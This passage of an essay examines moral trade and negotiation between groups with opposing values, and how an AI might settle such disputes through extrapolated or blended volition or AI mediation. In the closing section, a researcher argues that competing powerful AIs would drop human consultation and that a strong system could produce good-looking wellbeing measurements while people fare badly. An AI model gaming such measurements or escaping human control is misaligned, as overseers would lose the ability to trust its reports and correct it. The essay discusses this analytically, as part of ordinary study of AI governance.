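Participants gave up nothing by answering, so the percentages probably overstate how many people would sign. The deals were also undemanding, since people only had to withdraw a gift that an opponent's gift would have cancelled. Nobody had to live under a law they opposed. The surveys show that most people don't object to bargaining with moral opponents as such, but they are much weaker evidence about whether groups A and B would trade control of the land for control of the rules on bodies.

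Pelc suggests in the abstract of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, that trading may itself reduce polarisation by making people more tolerant. The 2025 draft provides little support for this. Participants who had just learned that their opponent accepted the deal viewed the other side somewhat more favourably, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Opposite aims and other people's lives

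Rebecca and Christopher could not have made their deal without Oxfam, because on gun control itself whatever one gains the other loses. People who disagree about one issue need another to trade on, and Pelc argues that political polarisation makes such issues scarcer. When opinions on religion, climate and vaccination all line up with party loyalty, opponents find fewer causes they both support or that one side cares little about. If B came to want the land developed mainly because A wants it left wild, giving up the land would no longer be a small sacrifice for B.

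Similar values can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Since no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob, they could each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other.

Wishes about how other people live cause a different problem. Pelc describes a Jewish employee who covers Christmas for a Christian colleague, who covers the Sabbath in return. This works easily because neither minds what the other does on those days. A and B could similarly divide territory if A only wanted its own members to keep the bodies they were born with. But if A objects to anyone altering their body, it will still object when B's members do so across a border or in another galaxy. B can then offer to make fewer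 alterations, but only by giving up something it cares about.

A majority with such wishes may also prefer a ban to a trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that majority rule could forbid things that most people care little about but a minority values highly. In a summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. Someone who values pleasure above all might see these laws as bans on the best goods that money can buy.

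Some people want their opponents to do badly. In the symposium on Muldoon's book, the philosopher Fred D'Agostino argues that people who despise each other may refuse a deal that benefits both, because the other side's gain is repugnant to them. Suppose A and B each subtract half of the other's score from their own. The exchange is then worth 8 − 4 = 4 to each, and an even split is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so they should still trade. If they subtract all of the other's score, both arrangements are worth zero and they gain nothing by trading. If they subtract even more, they will prefer the even split because it leaves the other side with less.

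By this reckoning, only intense hostility would remove all the gains from the exchange, though milder hostility shrinks them. Muldoon hopes that everyday contact, especially through markets, will gradually show people what they gain from others' differences. He concedes to D'Agostino that this won't persuade everyone. Frazer adds that some people value living among others like themselves, and that giving up wealth to do so need not be irrational. Others may take what they want by force if they can. Better communication can correct apparent opposition that comes from misunderstanding, but these people may already understand each other well.

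### Things that cannot be divided

Parties may also have to choose between two outcomes with nothing in between. Ord imagines two people who could spend Sunday afternoon working on the same project, but each thinks the other's project is less valuable. Suppose each values a joint afternoon on their own project at 10, a joint afternoon on the other's at 3, and working alone at 4. Neither would agree to just work on the other's project, because each would rather work alone. If they face this choice every week, they can take turns, which gives each an average of 6.5. If they have only one Sunday, they can flip a coin, which is also worth 6.5 on average to each before the flip. Alternatively, one could join the other's project in return for a donation to a charity that the person joining chooses.

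Each of these solutions has limits when a powerful AI makes the decision. Taking turns requires decisions that people can repeat or reverse. If one group cuts down an ancient forest, the next group can't have it as wilderness. A lottery is fair beforehand, but whoever loses may have a strong reason to resist the result. Compensation requires something the loser would accept in exchange, which may not exist for some losses.

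### Protected values

A protected value, also called a sacred value, is one that its holder refuses to trade for material gain, which is different from wanting something very much. The bargaining theory in the previous section represents a party's values as numbers, so a large enough gain on one matter can make up for a loss on another. If some members of A hold the land sacred, B's offer of control over bodily alteration may insult them, and a larger offer may insult them more.

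In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki published experiments on this reaction with Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Participants considered hypothetical peace deals that required their own side to give up something important, such as land or the refugees' claim to return to their former homes. Some deals also offered a material benefit, such as financial aid, or a symbolic sacrifice by the opponent over something it held sacred.

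Among people who treated the matter as sacred, adding material benefits increased anger and support for violent opposition. Adding a sacrifice by the opponent reduced both, even though it brought no material benefit. Other participants responded to the material benefits more as a bargaining theorist would expect. Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod found something similar when they talked with political leaders in the region, some of whom dismissed offers of aid but were interested in an apology or recognition from the other side.

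These experiments measured what people said about imaginary deals, and people who opposed a deal less did not necessarily accept it. Still, the results suggest that some conflicts over sacred values need a different kind of concession, and that a larger payment could make them worse. People reacted less strongly when both sides gave up something sacred. For moral markets, Ord suggests a related remedy: a currency that people could spend only on moral services, so that nobody would have to exchange a principle for ordinary money.

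People may also trade badly over values that are not sacred. In 2000 Fieke Harinck, Carsten De Dreu and Annelies van Vianen compared negotiations about interests, such as personal gain, with negotiations about values and about questions of fact. Negotiators could do well by giving way on issues that mattered less to them in return for gains on issues that mattered more. Those negotiating about interests were at first more inclined than those negotiating about values to believe that one side could gain only at the other's expense, but they made more of these trades and reached better joint outcomes. So opponents in a moral dispute may miss trades that would benefit both sides. A negotiator who sees a concession as a compromise of principle, rather than a loss, has less reason to look for something in return.

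An AI would therefore have to learn which values people refuse to trade away, as well as how much they care about each issue. It might also have to judge whether people are sincere, because a party can avoid making concessions by pretending its demand is sacred. The same difficulty arises in designs that use a parliament of simulated delegates, if some delegates are fanatics.

### Offers and threats

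An offer gives the other party a new option and leaves it no worse off if it refuses, whereas a threat makes refusing worse than if the threat had not been made. Suppose that without a settlement a court would give A and B 5 points each. B announces that it will ruin the land for everyone unless A gives up three-quarters of the land and its say over bodies. If A gives in, it gets 2 points. If it refuses and B carries out the threat, A gets only 1 point, from its half share in the decision about bodies. A may well give in, leaving it 3 points worse off than if B had been unable to make demands. B would also lose a point by ruining the land, so the threat works only if A believes that B has committed itself to carrying it out.

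Moral differences like the one that let Victoria and Paul trade also give people more to threaten each other with. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice is indifferent to their suffering. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources for purposes he thinks worthless. She would have no reason to mistreat them if she could not bargain with him. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world worse than it would have been without her.

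A world where people bargain can therefore be worse than one where nobody does, especially if people carry out some of their threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones. Suppose someone thinks that a galaxy full of suffering is 100 times as bad as a galaxy full of happiness is good. If people use 1% of galaxies to carry out threats and fill the other 99% with happiness, that person will judge the whole slightly worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, scrupulous people may lose most of their resources to unscrupulous ones.

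Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth and that little public writing on the subject exists, partly because researchers fear that drawing attention to threats could encourage them. They are unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. Making agreements easier to enforce is not enough to solve the problem, because a device that lets Paul prove he will keep his promise to Victoria could also let Alice prove she will carry out her threat.

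It can also be hard to tell an offer from a threat. Ord imagines someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He appears to be offering a moral trade, but he created the harm he is offering to end. So whether Victoria's deal is fair depends on what Paul would have eaten without it. Ord calls confidence about this "counterfactual trust". Contracts cannot provide it, because they can penalise Paul for eating meat but cannot establish what he would have eaten without the deal. Ord doubts that such incentives would make moral trade harmful overall, since people who thought their offers were making things worse would stop making them. That is a reasonable answer for offers to buy good behaviour, but it gives less protection against Alice, who can approach Bob even if he never offers to pay anyone.

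### Testing a particular conflict

To find out whether a conflict leaves room for a good trade, one can ask both sides these questions:

- How much of one disputed matter would you give up to get your way on another? Different answers mean that the sides can probably trade. If the answers match, they need to bring in something else that they value differently or both support.
- Would you still object if the others did as they liked somewhere you would never see? If so, separating the two sides will not settle the dispute.
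- Does an offer of money or other material benefits make you more willing to concede, or does it offend you? Someone who takes offence may respond better if the opponent gives up something of moral importance.
- What would you do if nobody could pay you or give you anything to act differently? A party that would do harm only to win concessions is making a threat.

At Devil's Tower, if the climbers want the rock on most days and the Lakota want it on only a few, dividing up the days could satisfy both. But if some Lakota regard all climbing there as desecration, dividing up the days won't address their main objection, and an offer to pay for extra climbing days could make them angrier. The climbers might get further by publicly recognising the site as sacred and giving up a route they prize. If the climbers started climbing during rituals so that the Lakota would pay them to stay away, the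 Lakota would be worse off than if the climbers had never thought of bargaining, even if both sides signed an agreement.

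## How failures of communication limit negotiation

Dividing the days at Devil's Tower would work only if the climbers and the Lakota each learned which days mattered to the other. People often miss a settlement that both sides would prefer, because they hide what they want, misjudge what the other side wants, or cannot take part in the talks. Extrapolation needs much of the same information about people, so some of these failures affect it too.

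### Hidden information

Suppose a seller would accept anything above $50 for a painting and a buyer would pay up to $70. Both would gain from a sale at $60. But neither knows the other's limit, so the seller has a reason to hold out for more and the buyer has a reason to offer less, and they may fail to reach a deal.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that changing the procedure cannot fully solve this problem. In their model, one person owns a single object that another might buy. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but treats the other's valuation as an independent random draw from a known range. Any value in a range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so neither person can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both. Under these assumptions, no procedure meets all four of these conditions:

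- Each person does best by reporting their valuation honestly if the other does too.
- Nobody who knows their own valuation expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never when the seller values it more.

The theorem applies even to ordinary haggling, where nobody expects honesty. A coordinator could ask both people for their true valuations in private, work out how they would have haggled, and carry out the result. Anyone who could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by haggling differently. Every way of haggling therefore has an honest equivalent to which the theorem applies.

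In the standard example, the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both people knew both numbers, they would trade whenever v was larger than c, which happens half the time. Their combined gain would average 1/6, counting no trade as zero. One way to get honest reports and complete all these trades is to charge the buyer c and pay the seller v. Neither can then improve the price by lying, but each collects the whole gain of v − c, so an outsider has to make up the difference, which averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy is enough.

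Without a subsidy, the best feasible procedure trades only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. If d stands for v − c, the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd = 9/64, taken from d = 1/4 to d = 1

This is 27/32, or about 84%, of the 1/6 that fully informed traders would gain. The procedure misses 7 of every 16 worthwhile trades, but these are the trades that would produce the smallest gains.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had studied a simple game that does equally well. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12, where c is the object's value to the seller and v is its value to the buyer. If the object is worth 0.50 to the seller and 0.70 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55. They do not trade, although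 any price between 0.50 and 0.70 would have benefited both.

The theorem does not apply when both people know that a trade is worthwhile. If the cost is certainly below 0.4 and the value certainly above 0.6, they can always trade at 0.5. The theorem can also fail if only a few valuations are possible. In one of Myerson and Satterthwaite's examples, the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. Even where the theorem does apply, Deng et al. proved in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* that some procedure always secures at least a constant fraction of the possible gain.

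Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* that economists have done little work on negotiations over several issues when each side has private information about all of them. But groups A and B face a temptation to misreport their values, similar to the one a buyer and seller face. Suppose an AI applies Nash's rule to whatever points the groups report, with the court's even split as the disagreement point. A really gives 8 points to land and 2 to bodies, but it claims to give 5 to each. The exchange then appears to leave A no better off than an even split, so the AI also gives A three-sixteenths of what it wants on bodies. A's true score rises from 8 to 8.375, and B's falls from 8 to 6.5. If B also claims to give 5 points to each matter, the exchange appears to benefit neither group. The AI may then choose the even split, which leaves each group with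 5.

Real negotiators face a similar choice when they decide how much to demand. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, combined 374 effects from 90 studies. They found that ambitious first offers brought much better terms when the parties reached a deal, but led to more failed talks. Their own experiments suggest that talks failed because the offers angered the recipients.

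Hidden information does not always prevent good settlements. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2024) found that people in laboratory negotiations over several issues often traded the efficient set of issues even though they lacked information about individual ones. To do this, they needed to be able to make deals that covered several issues at once. Successful pairs also tended to take turns making offers, each time meeting the other side's latest demand halfway.

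If an AI could read everyone's brain completely, as Yudkowsky imagines, people's valuations would no longer be private and the theorem would not apply. But an AI that learned from surveys and behaviour would depend on evidence that people control. If A's members knew that the AI would act on their predicted wishes, they would have a reason to talk and behave as if bodily alteration mattered more to them than it does.

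### When everyone has a veto

Muldoon's proposal that every citizen have a veto protects people from settlements that would harm them, but it also gives them a reason to appear harder to satisfy than they are. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, analyse this incentive in a three-player game. One player proposes a reform and can share the surplus it would create with the other two, who vote on the proposal. Each voter privately knows whether they would get a high or a low payoff if the reform failed. If the first proposal fails, the talks may collapse, or the proposer may get one last chance.

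Suppose the surplus is 100 and each of two voters would keep either 10 or 40 if the reform failed. Under unanimity, the proposer needs both votes. A voter who would keep 10 might reject an offer of 15, because rejecting it makes the proposer more likely to believe that the voter would keep 40 and to raise the next offer. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one of the two votes. A voter who seems to require a large offer may then receive nothing, because the proposer can secure the other vote instead.

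Piazolo and Vanberg find that voters therefore demand more under unanimity, and that talks are more likely to break down. Under majority rule, the proposer often does best to secure one vote immediately, whereas under unanimity it is often best to make an offer that may fail. These breakdowns are wasteful because the model assumes that the surplus is always large enough to satisfy everyone. But under majority rule, the reform can pass and leave the excluded voter with nothing, when that voter would have had 10 or 40 if it had failed.

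People don't vote in an extrapolation, so they can't get a better offer by refusing the first one. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) could still reward people for seeming opposed, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require more agreement to act than to hold back. A group that expected its opposition to stop the AI would have a reason to exaggerate that opposition wherever the AI might observe it.

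### Mistakes about the other side

People also miss settlements because they misjudge what others want. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) describes the common assumption that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. It quotes the American congressman Floyd Spence, who reasoned that the Soviets would accept an arms treaty only if it was in their interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's interest.

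In *Social perception in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie (1990) found that most negotiators enter talks expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. They distinguish two errors. In the first, a negotiator assumes that both sides have the same priorities, and so sees nothing to trade. If A wrongly assumes that B cares as much about land as A does, A will see no point in offering B control over bodies in return for the land, and might settle for an even split. In the second, a negotiator assumes that the sides disagree about an issue on which they want the same thing. For example, a company may want to train its workers so that they can do more kinds of job, while the workers want the training because it makes their jobs safer. If each side thinks the other is reluctant, they may agree on less training than both want.

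Bazerman describes an experiment by Leigh Thompson that tested for the second error. Pairs negotiated over eight issues, and on two of them both sides wanted the same outcome. Even so, 39% of pairs failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of these two issues. Those who did agree on it often believed they had beaten the other side. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people with compatible interests commonly settle for outcomes that are worse for both.

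Talking can correct these mistakes. Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators did most of their learning in the first few minutes, and that those who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned late. According to *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, many negotiators lose some of the bias as they talk and discover ways for both sides to gain. But participants in these experiments usually have no history of conflict, so groups that have fought for years may not learn as quickly.

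Negotiators can also learn about each other's priorities without asking directly. Bazerman recommends making several offers at once that the negotiator values equally. A could offer B a choice between two packages. In the first, A takes all the land and B decides about bodies. In the second, A decides about bodies and takes three-quarters of the land. Each is worth 8 points to A, but the first is worth 8 to B and the second only 0.5. B would strongly prefer the first package, which would show A that B cares more about bodies than land.

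Even a good offer may fail because people tend to think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent. Ross (1995) calls this tendency reactive devaluation in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*. Bazerman reports an experiment in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge a proposal for reducing nuclear arms. They told one group, correctly, that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and led another to believe it came from President Reagan.

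| Whom the proposal favoured | Gorbachev named as author | Reagan named as author |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | 56% | 27% |
| Both sides equally | 28% | 45% |
| The United States | 16% | 27% |

44% of participants thought the proposal was at least even-handed when they believed it was Gorbachev's, compared with 72% when they believed it was Reagan's. Other accounts of the experiment give a higher figure for Reagan, which would make the effect larger.

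Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found the same tendency in a conflict with much more at stake for the participants. Israeli Jews rated a plan written by Israelis lower when the researchers attributed it to Palestinians. Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought the other side had written it.

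Some of this suspicion is reasonable. If B eagerly offers A a piece of land, B may know something bad about the soil. But A makes a mistake if it still discounts the offer after inspecting the land. Extrapolation should handle these mistakes well, because an A that "knew more" would know B's priorities and could judge the terms on their merits. The real A might still distrust the AI's conclusion if A thought B's allies had built the AI.

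### Different meanings and unclear values

Two groups, A and B, can agree on words without agreeing on what to do. Both might sign a promise to protect the land, with A meaning that nobody should build there and B meaning that people should farm it without ruining the soil. They would discover the disagreement when B started farming. Different words can also hide a compromise that both groups would accept. If B demands "freedom" over bodies and A insists on "respect" for them, both may be content with a rule that lets adults decide for themselves after a year's delay. Yet they may refuse to discuss it because each side's slogan sounds like a threat to the other.

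Negotiators have to fill in whatever the other side leaves unsaid. In *Negotiating Deals*, De Dreu (2014) finds that they often do so from their own point of view, which limits the options they consider. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether reactive devaluation arises partly because people interpret a proposal's terms differently depending on who wrote it. If so, people on opposite sides may understand the same text as different proposals. Telling them how good the terms are would then help little until they agreed on what the terms meant.

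People may also be unable to say what they value. A member of A may feel uneasy about bodily alteration without knowing whether the unease comes from fear of illness, dislike of vanity or a belief about how people ought to live. If asked to divide ten points between land and bodies, this person might write 5 and 5, although their choices over the years would show something closer to 8 and 2. An honest mistake like this does the same damage as the lie described earlier, because if both groups make it, the exchange again appears to benefit no one.

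An AI that extrapolates people's values also has to interpret what they say. It must decide what A's members mean by "protecting the land" before it can predict what they would want if they knew more, and what they mean by "a good person" before it can model them as the people they wish they were. It may find patterns in their choices that they cannot describe, which would help with the 5 and 5. But negotiators can object when they read a draft that misrepresents them. If an AI misinterprets people and acts without showing them its interpretation, they may not notice until they see the results.

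### Too many people, and people who cannot speak

The examples so far involve two or three parties, but a powerful AI could affect about eight billion people, who form about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. If each person spoke to every other person for one minute, without stopping, the conversations would take about 15,000 years. Giving everyone a veto would not work either. Even if each person had a 99.9999% chance of accepting a settlement, about 8,000 people would probably refuse it.

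Representatives reduce the number of conversations. A thousand delegates form only 499,500 pairs, but each delegate would speak for eight million people on average and would have to know what those people wanted. The delegates would also have far more issues to discuss. According to *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022), people who face more issues tend to split them into many small sets. This separates issues that they could have traded against each other, and the agreements are worse for both sides. For example, if one committee dealt with land and another with bodies, each might split its own matter evenly, and neither would notice that a concession on land could be traded for one on bodies.

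Adding people does not necessarily make negotiators worse at finding joint gains. *The “fixed” pie perception and strategy in dyadic versus multiparty negotiations* (Kern, Brett and colleagues, 2020) argues that people who negotiate in larger groups are less inclined than those who negotiate in pairs to assume that one side's gain is another's loss. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the groups studied reached agreements as effective as those of the pairs. This is encouraging for a meeting of delegates, but it offers little evidence about how eight billion people could tell the delegates what they want.

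An AI using extrapolation would need about eight billion models, one for each person, and could run them without arranging any conversations. But under CEV it would also have to model how people influence one another, so the number of relationships would still matter.

Infants, future people and animals may be affected by a settlement, but they can't make or refuse an offer, and bargaining gives little to a party that can't refuse. A settlement can be a Pareto improvement for everyone who negotiates it and still be terrible for someone who was absent. For example, if B gets control over bodily alteration in return for the land, B's rules might let parents alter their infants. A and B would each gain 3 points over an even split, but those totals wouldn't include the effects on the infants.

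Representatives can speak for those who cannot take part in a negotiation, but they may disagree about what to say. Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists, who disagree about whether to preserve wild habitats, could both claim to represent wild animals, and the animals cannot settle the dispute. Whoever speaks for infants, future people or animals must predict what they want or what is good for them, so negotiating on their behalf involves some of the same guesswork as extrapolation.

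An extrapolating AI would have difficulty guessing what infants, future people and animals would want. What an infant would want as an adult depends on the upbringing that the AI imagines. The AI's own actions partly determine which future people will exist, so it has no fixed set of people to extrapolate. Extrapolating a chicken's wishes would mean imagining one that understood farming, economics and its own prospects, and such a creature would hardly be a chicken. CEV avoids the problem with animals by extrapolating only humankind, but animals then count only as far as extrapolated humans care about them.

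### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides may fully understand each other and still fail to settle. Fearon blames wars between rational states partly on hidden information and partly on their inability to commit to a deal both would prefer to fighting.

Fearon's example of two people who could divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight over it can illustrate this problem. Suppose that the two people, A and B, can't spend the money until next year. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning, so fighting is worth $30 to each. By next year A will be much stronger and would have a 90% chance of winning. A could promise to give B $40 next year and keep $60, which would leave both better off than a fight now. But by then B would expect to lose $10 by fighting, so A could keep all the money and B would have no reason to resist. B can foresee this and so fights now, even though neither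 side has hidden anything or misunderstood the other.

A group that is about to gain sole control of a powerful AI is in A's position, however sincerely it promises to share the benefits. More conversation will help only if it leads to something that binds the group, such as an outside enforcer or an immediate transfer of part of the power. Extrapolation doesn't remove this problem. Even if an AI could accurately predict what humankind wants, its developers could promise to have it act on everyone's extrapolated wishes, then make it follow only theirs once it works.

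### Conflicts that better talk cannot settle

If A and B had the same priorities and still wanted opposite things, they would learn from an honest conversation only that they had nothing to trade. Spence's reasoning about the arms treaty would then be correct. A clearer explanation also won't persuade members of A who hold the land sacred.

Sometimes people want the other side to lose. *Concessions for concessions sake* presented a peace settlement to a representative sample of Jewish Israelis, keeping the terms the same but varying whether the result was described as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis or for the Palestinians. The description strongly influenced approval, though its effect depended on whether the study had first provoked indignation. Some hostility may therefore come from rhetoric, and calmer language might reduce it, but people who are angry about something their opponent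 actually did are not simply misinformed.

More information can make agreement harder. Bochet and colleagues found that it helped people reach agreement when there was little to gain, but could hinder agreement when there was a lot. People took more risks and disagreed about what division would be fair. Once A learns how much B stands to gain, it may feel entitled to a larger share and reject a deal it would otherwise have signed. Extrapolation would give both groups this information too. If they still disagreed about fairness when fully informed, the AI could identify exactly what the dispute was about but would still need a rule for settling it.

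An outsider often can't tell a real conflict from a failure of communication, because someone who is bluffing and someone who will never concede may make the same demand. Bazerman describes a procedure that could help, which he credits to the negotiation analyst Howard Raiffa. After signing an agreement, the parties ask a third party to look for a better one, and each can veto the new terms and keep the old. If A and B had settled for an even split, a third party who knew their true priorities would find the exchange. If both had given 8 points to the land, the third party would find nothing better for both within those two matters, however well it understood the parties.

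## What AI help changes in negotiation

Raiffa's third party has to learn both sides' true priorities and look for terms that each would prefer. An AI could do that for far more people than a human mediator could. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave technology a similar role long before the software existed. In their proposal, coherent blended volition (CBV), real people use technology to help them build shared values that each accepts as keeping the essence of their own. A powerful AI would then take its goals from those values.

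### Blending views

Goertzel had earlier proposed "coherent aggregated volition", but the name made people think of an average. Averaging the views of groups A and B would give half-protected land and half-strict rules on bodies, which nobody in either group believes in. A blend keeps the most important parts of each view and combines them into something new. Suppose A and B talk for months and discover that A mainly fears irreparable damage, while B mainly fears living under other people's permanent decisions. They might agree that people may use land and alter bodies in any way that a later generation could undo, a principle neither group started with. Each group would then keep part of what it cares about on both matters, whereas in the exchange each surrenders one matter to keep the other. Members of A who think nobody should touch wild land at all would still have to say whether enough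 of their view had survived.

Goertzel and Pitt take their method from the mediator Adam Kahane, whose approach helped opponents in South Africa find a peaceful way out of apartheid. The opponents imagined possible futures together in great detail. Goertzel and Pitt think this works because people form bonds as they go, discuss concrete situations instead of abstractions, and reach ideas that nobody with a single point of view would have had. They wanted internet tools to do the same worldwide, through long exchanges between people who would not normally meet. An AI could moderate the discussions, summarise each round and pick out the disagreements for the next. On routine questions it could act on a profile of each person's beliefs, as long as people could still step in.

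Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), software extrapolates people's wishes and finds where they agree. Under coherent blended volition (CBV), people do this themselves, and technology helps them talk. Goertzel and Pitt object that programmers could implement CEV in many ways and would have to use their judgement to choose one. They also see no strong reason to expect extrapolated wishes to converge. They accept that people who explore the future together will do some extrapolating. A member of A who learned in these talks that bodily alteration was safe might drop the objection to it, as an extrapolating AI would predict, but this person would have heard the evidence and could have rejected it.

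Any agreement CBV produces is actual agreement among the participants. Everyone has to accept the blend, so each participant has something close to a veto, which gives them a reason to exaggerate how much of their view is essential. If they never agreed, they would need another way to decide. CBV also falls somewhere between negotiation and extrapolation, because negotiators keep their own values, while people who build a blend may change theirs in the process.

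### Uber in Taiwan

Audrey Tang, a programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, presented one public consultation as an example of CBV. In 2015 Uber was competing with Taiwan's licensed taxis, and people disagreed about whether the government should allow Uber to do so. vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers ran with government support, put the question on Pol.is, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that such platforms use machine learning to group people who vote alike and highlight the statements that unite or divide the groups. Participants could not reply to each other, so anyone who wanted influence had to write something that people outside their own group would support.

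Supporters and opponents of Uber formed separate groups at first. Over several weeks, statements about insurance, registration and the quality of taxi service won support from both groups. Officials then discussed these points with Uber and the taxi associations. The government drew up rules that allowed app-based taxis without the usual yellow paint, as long as they did not charge less than the metered fare.

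Pol.is mainly corrected each side's mistaken view of the other. It let supporters of Uber and of the taxis see that they both wanted insured passengers, which they might never have learned from a public quarrel. The software did not write the compromise and could not enforce it. Taiwan's government could turn the result into law, but Uber still suspended its service there in early 2017 in a dispute over fines, returning two months later with licensed rental companies. The participants were also volunteers, so their agreement did not show that every taxi driver accepted the terms.

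### Whether the process could survive much stronger AI

Tang later discussed CBV with the pseudonymous AI safety researcher plex. Tang argued that human communities are already the superintelligence people are looking for, and that AI should coach them rather than replace their judgement. Each community would have its own AI steward, which Tang calls a "Kami", concerned only with that community. Communities would settle their own affairs and negotiate over what they share.

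plex doubted that such modest systems would last. Suppose some AIs become far more capable than people and compete with one another for resources. An AI that spends resources on consulting people will tend to lose ground to one that does not. Nobody has to plan this, because handing over one more decision is always convenient. A rule that required every AI to look after people would not help much either, since competitors would comply as cheaply as they could.

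Tang replied that the main developers could bind the rest, as governments did when they phased out the refrigerant Freon before its replacements were ready at scale. Communities could also publish measurements of how well people were doing, so that any loss of influence would be obvious. plex thought unrestricted AI would be far more profitable than Freon was, and that a powerful enough system would learn to produce good measurements while people did badly.

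Tang and plex still agreed that a well-coordinated humanity might notice that the next step in AI was unsafe and decline to take it, and plex thought blending might lead there. But plex suspected that two hundred years of blending would produce a world that horrified people today. Tang answered that people from two hundred years ago might feel the same about our world. CEV could also reach distant conclusions that horrify people today. Under CBV people at least approve each step, though Carlsmith's doubts about step-by-step approval apply here too.

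plex's main objection is about power, and it applies to every negotiated settlement. People who bargain with, or through, AIs that will soon be much stronger than they are resemble the weakening side in Fearon's example. A better blend of values will not protect them unless something keeps the stronger party to the agreement. Tang's answer depends on people building those restraints first, and neither of them could point to a case in which anyone had restrained a technology of comparable economic value.

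### AI as a mediator

Mediators often meet each side privately before proposing anything. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built an AI that works this way, which they describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

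Groups of about five people spent 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The software counted the predicted rankings as votes and returned the top drafts. The members ranked these drafts and privately wrote criticisms of the winner. The first model then drafted revisions, the members ranked those, and they finally chose between the original winner and the top revision. The procedure involves a small extrapolation, since predicted votes decide which statements people see, but people choose among those statements.

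The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them recruited online. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so this isn't evidence that the AI would beat a professional. The AI also wrote its statements in seconds, while people needed several minutes.

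The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the two sides, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that unanimously took one side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when other participants only read and rated each other's opinions. When groups had preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's, they also seemed to converge after reading it. The method of private mediation may therefore explain the change better than anything special about the AI.

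Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Views moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit, which people had been arguing about for years, did not move.

A mediator of this kind helps most with misunderstandings. If A and B each wrote down their reasons, the AI could notice that both would accept a delay before bodily alteration and suggest it in words that neither side associates with an enemy. That might prevent reactive devaluation, in which people undervalue a good offer because it comes from an opponent. But people may distrust the AI instead. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in an AI-facilitated deliberation,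 especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

The Habermas Machine does not bargain, however. Participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, and A and B could both endorse "protecting the land" while meaning different things. Its counting rule also ignores how strongly people feel. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives the Schulze method as an example of such a rule and explains that adding up strengths of feeling would reward people who exaggerate. But if one option would win a majority vote against each of the others, the Schulze method picks it, so A's majority could still outvote the exchange. A compromise could win only if the AI left out the draft that gave A everything, or if some of A's members preferred the compromise.

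According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement. That is a good answer for a public discussion, but an AI that must decide what to do with the land needs more than an accurate description of the dispute.

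Mediation also takes people's time, however fast the mediator is. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If all eight billion people spent 15 minutes on one question, that would take two billion hours. Infants and future people are left out because they cannot write an opinion.

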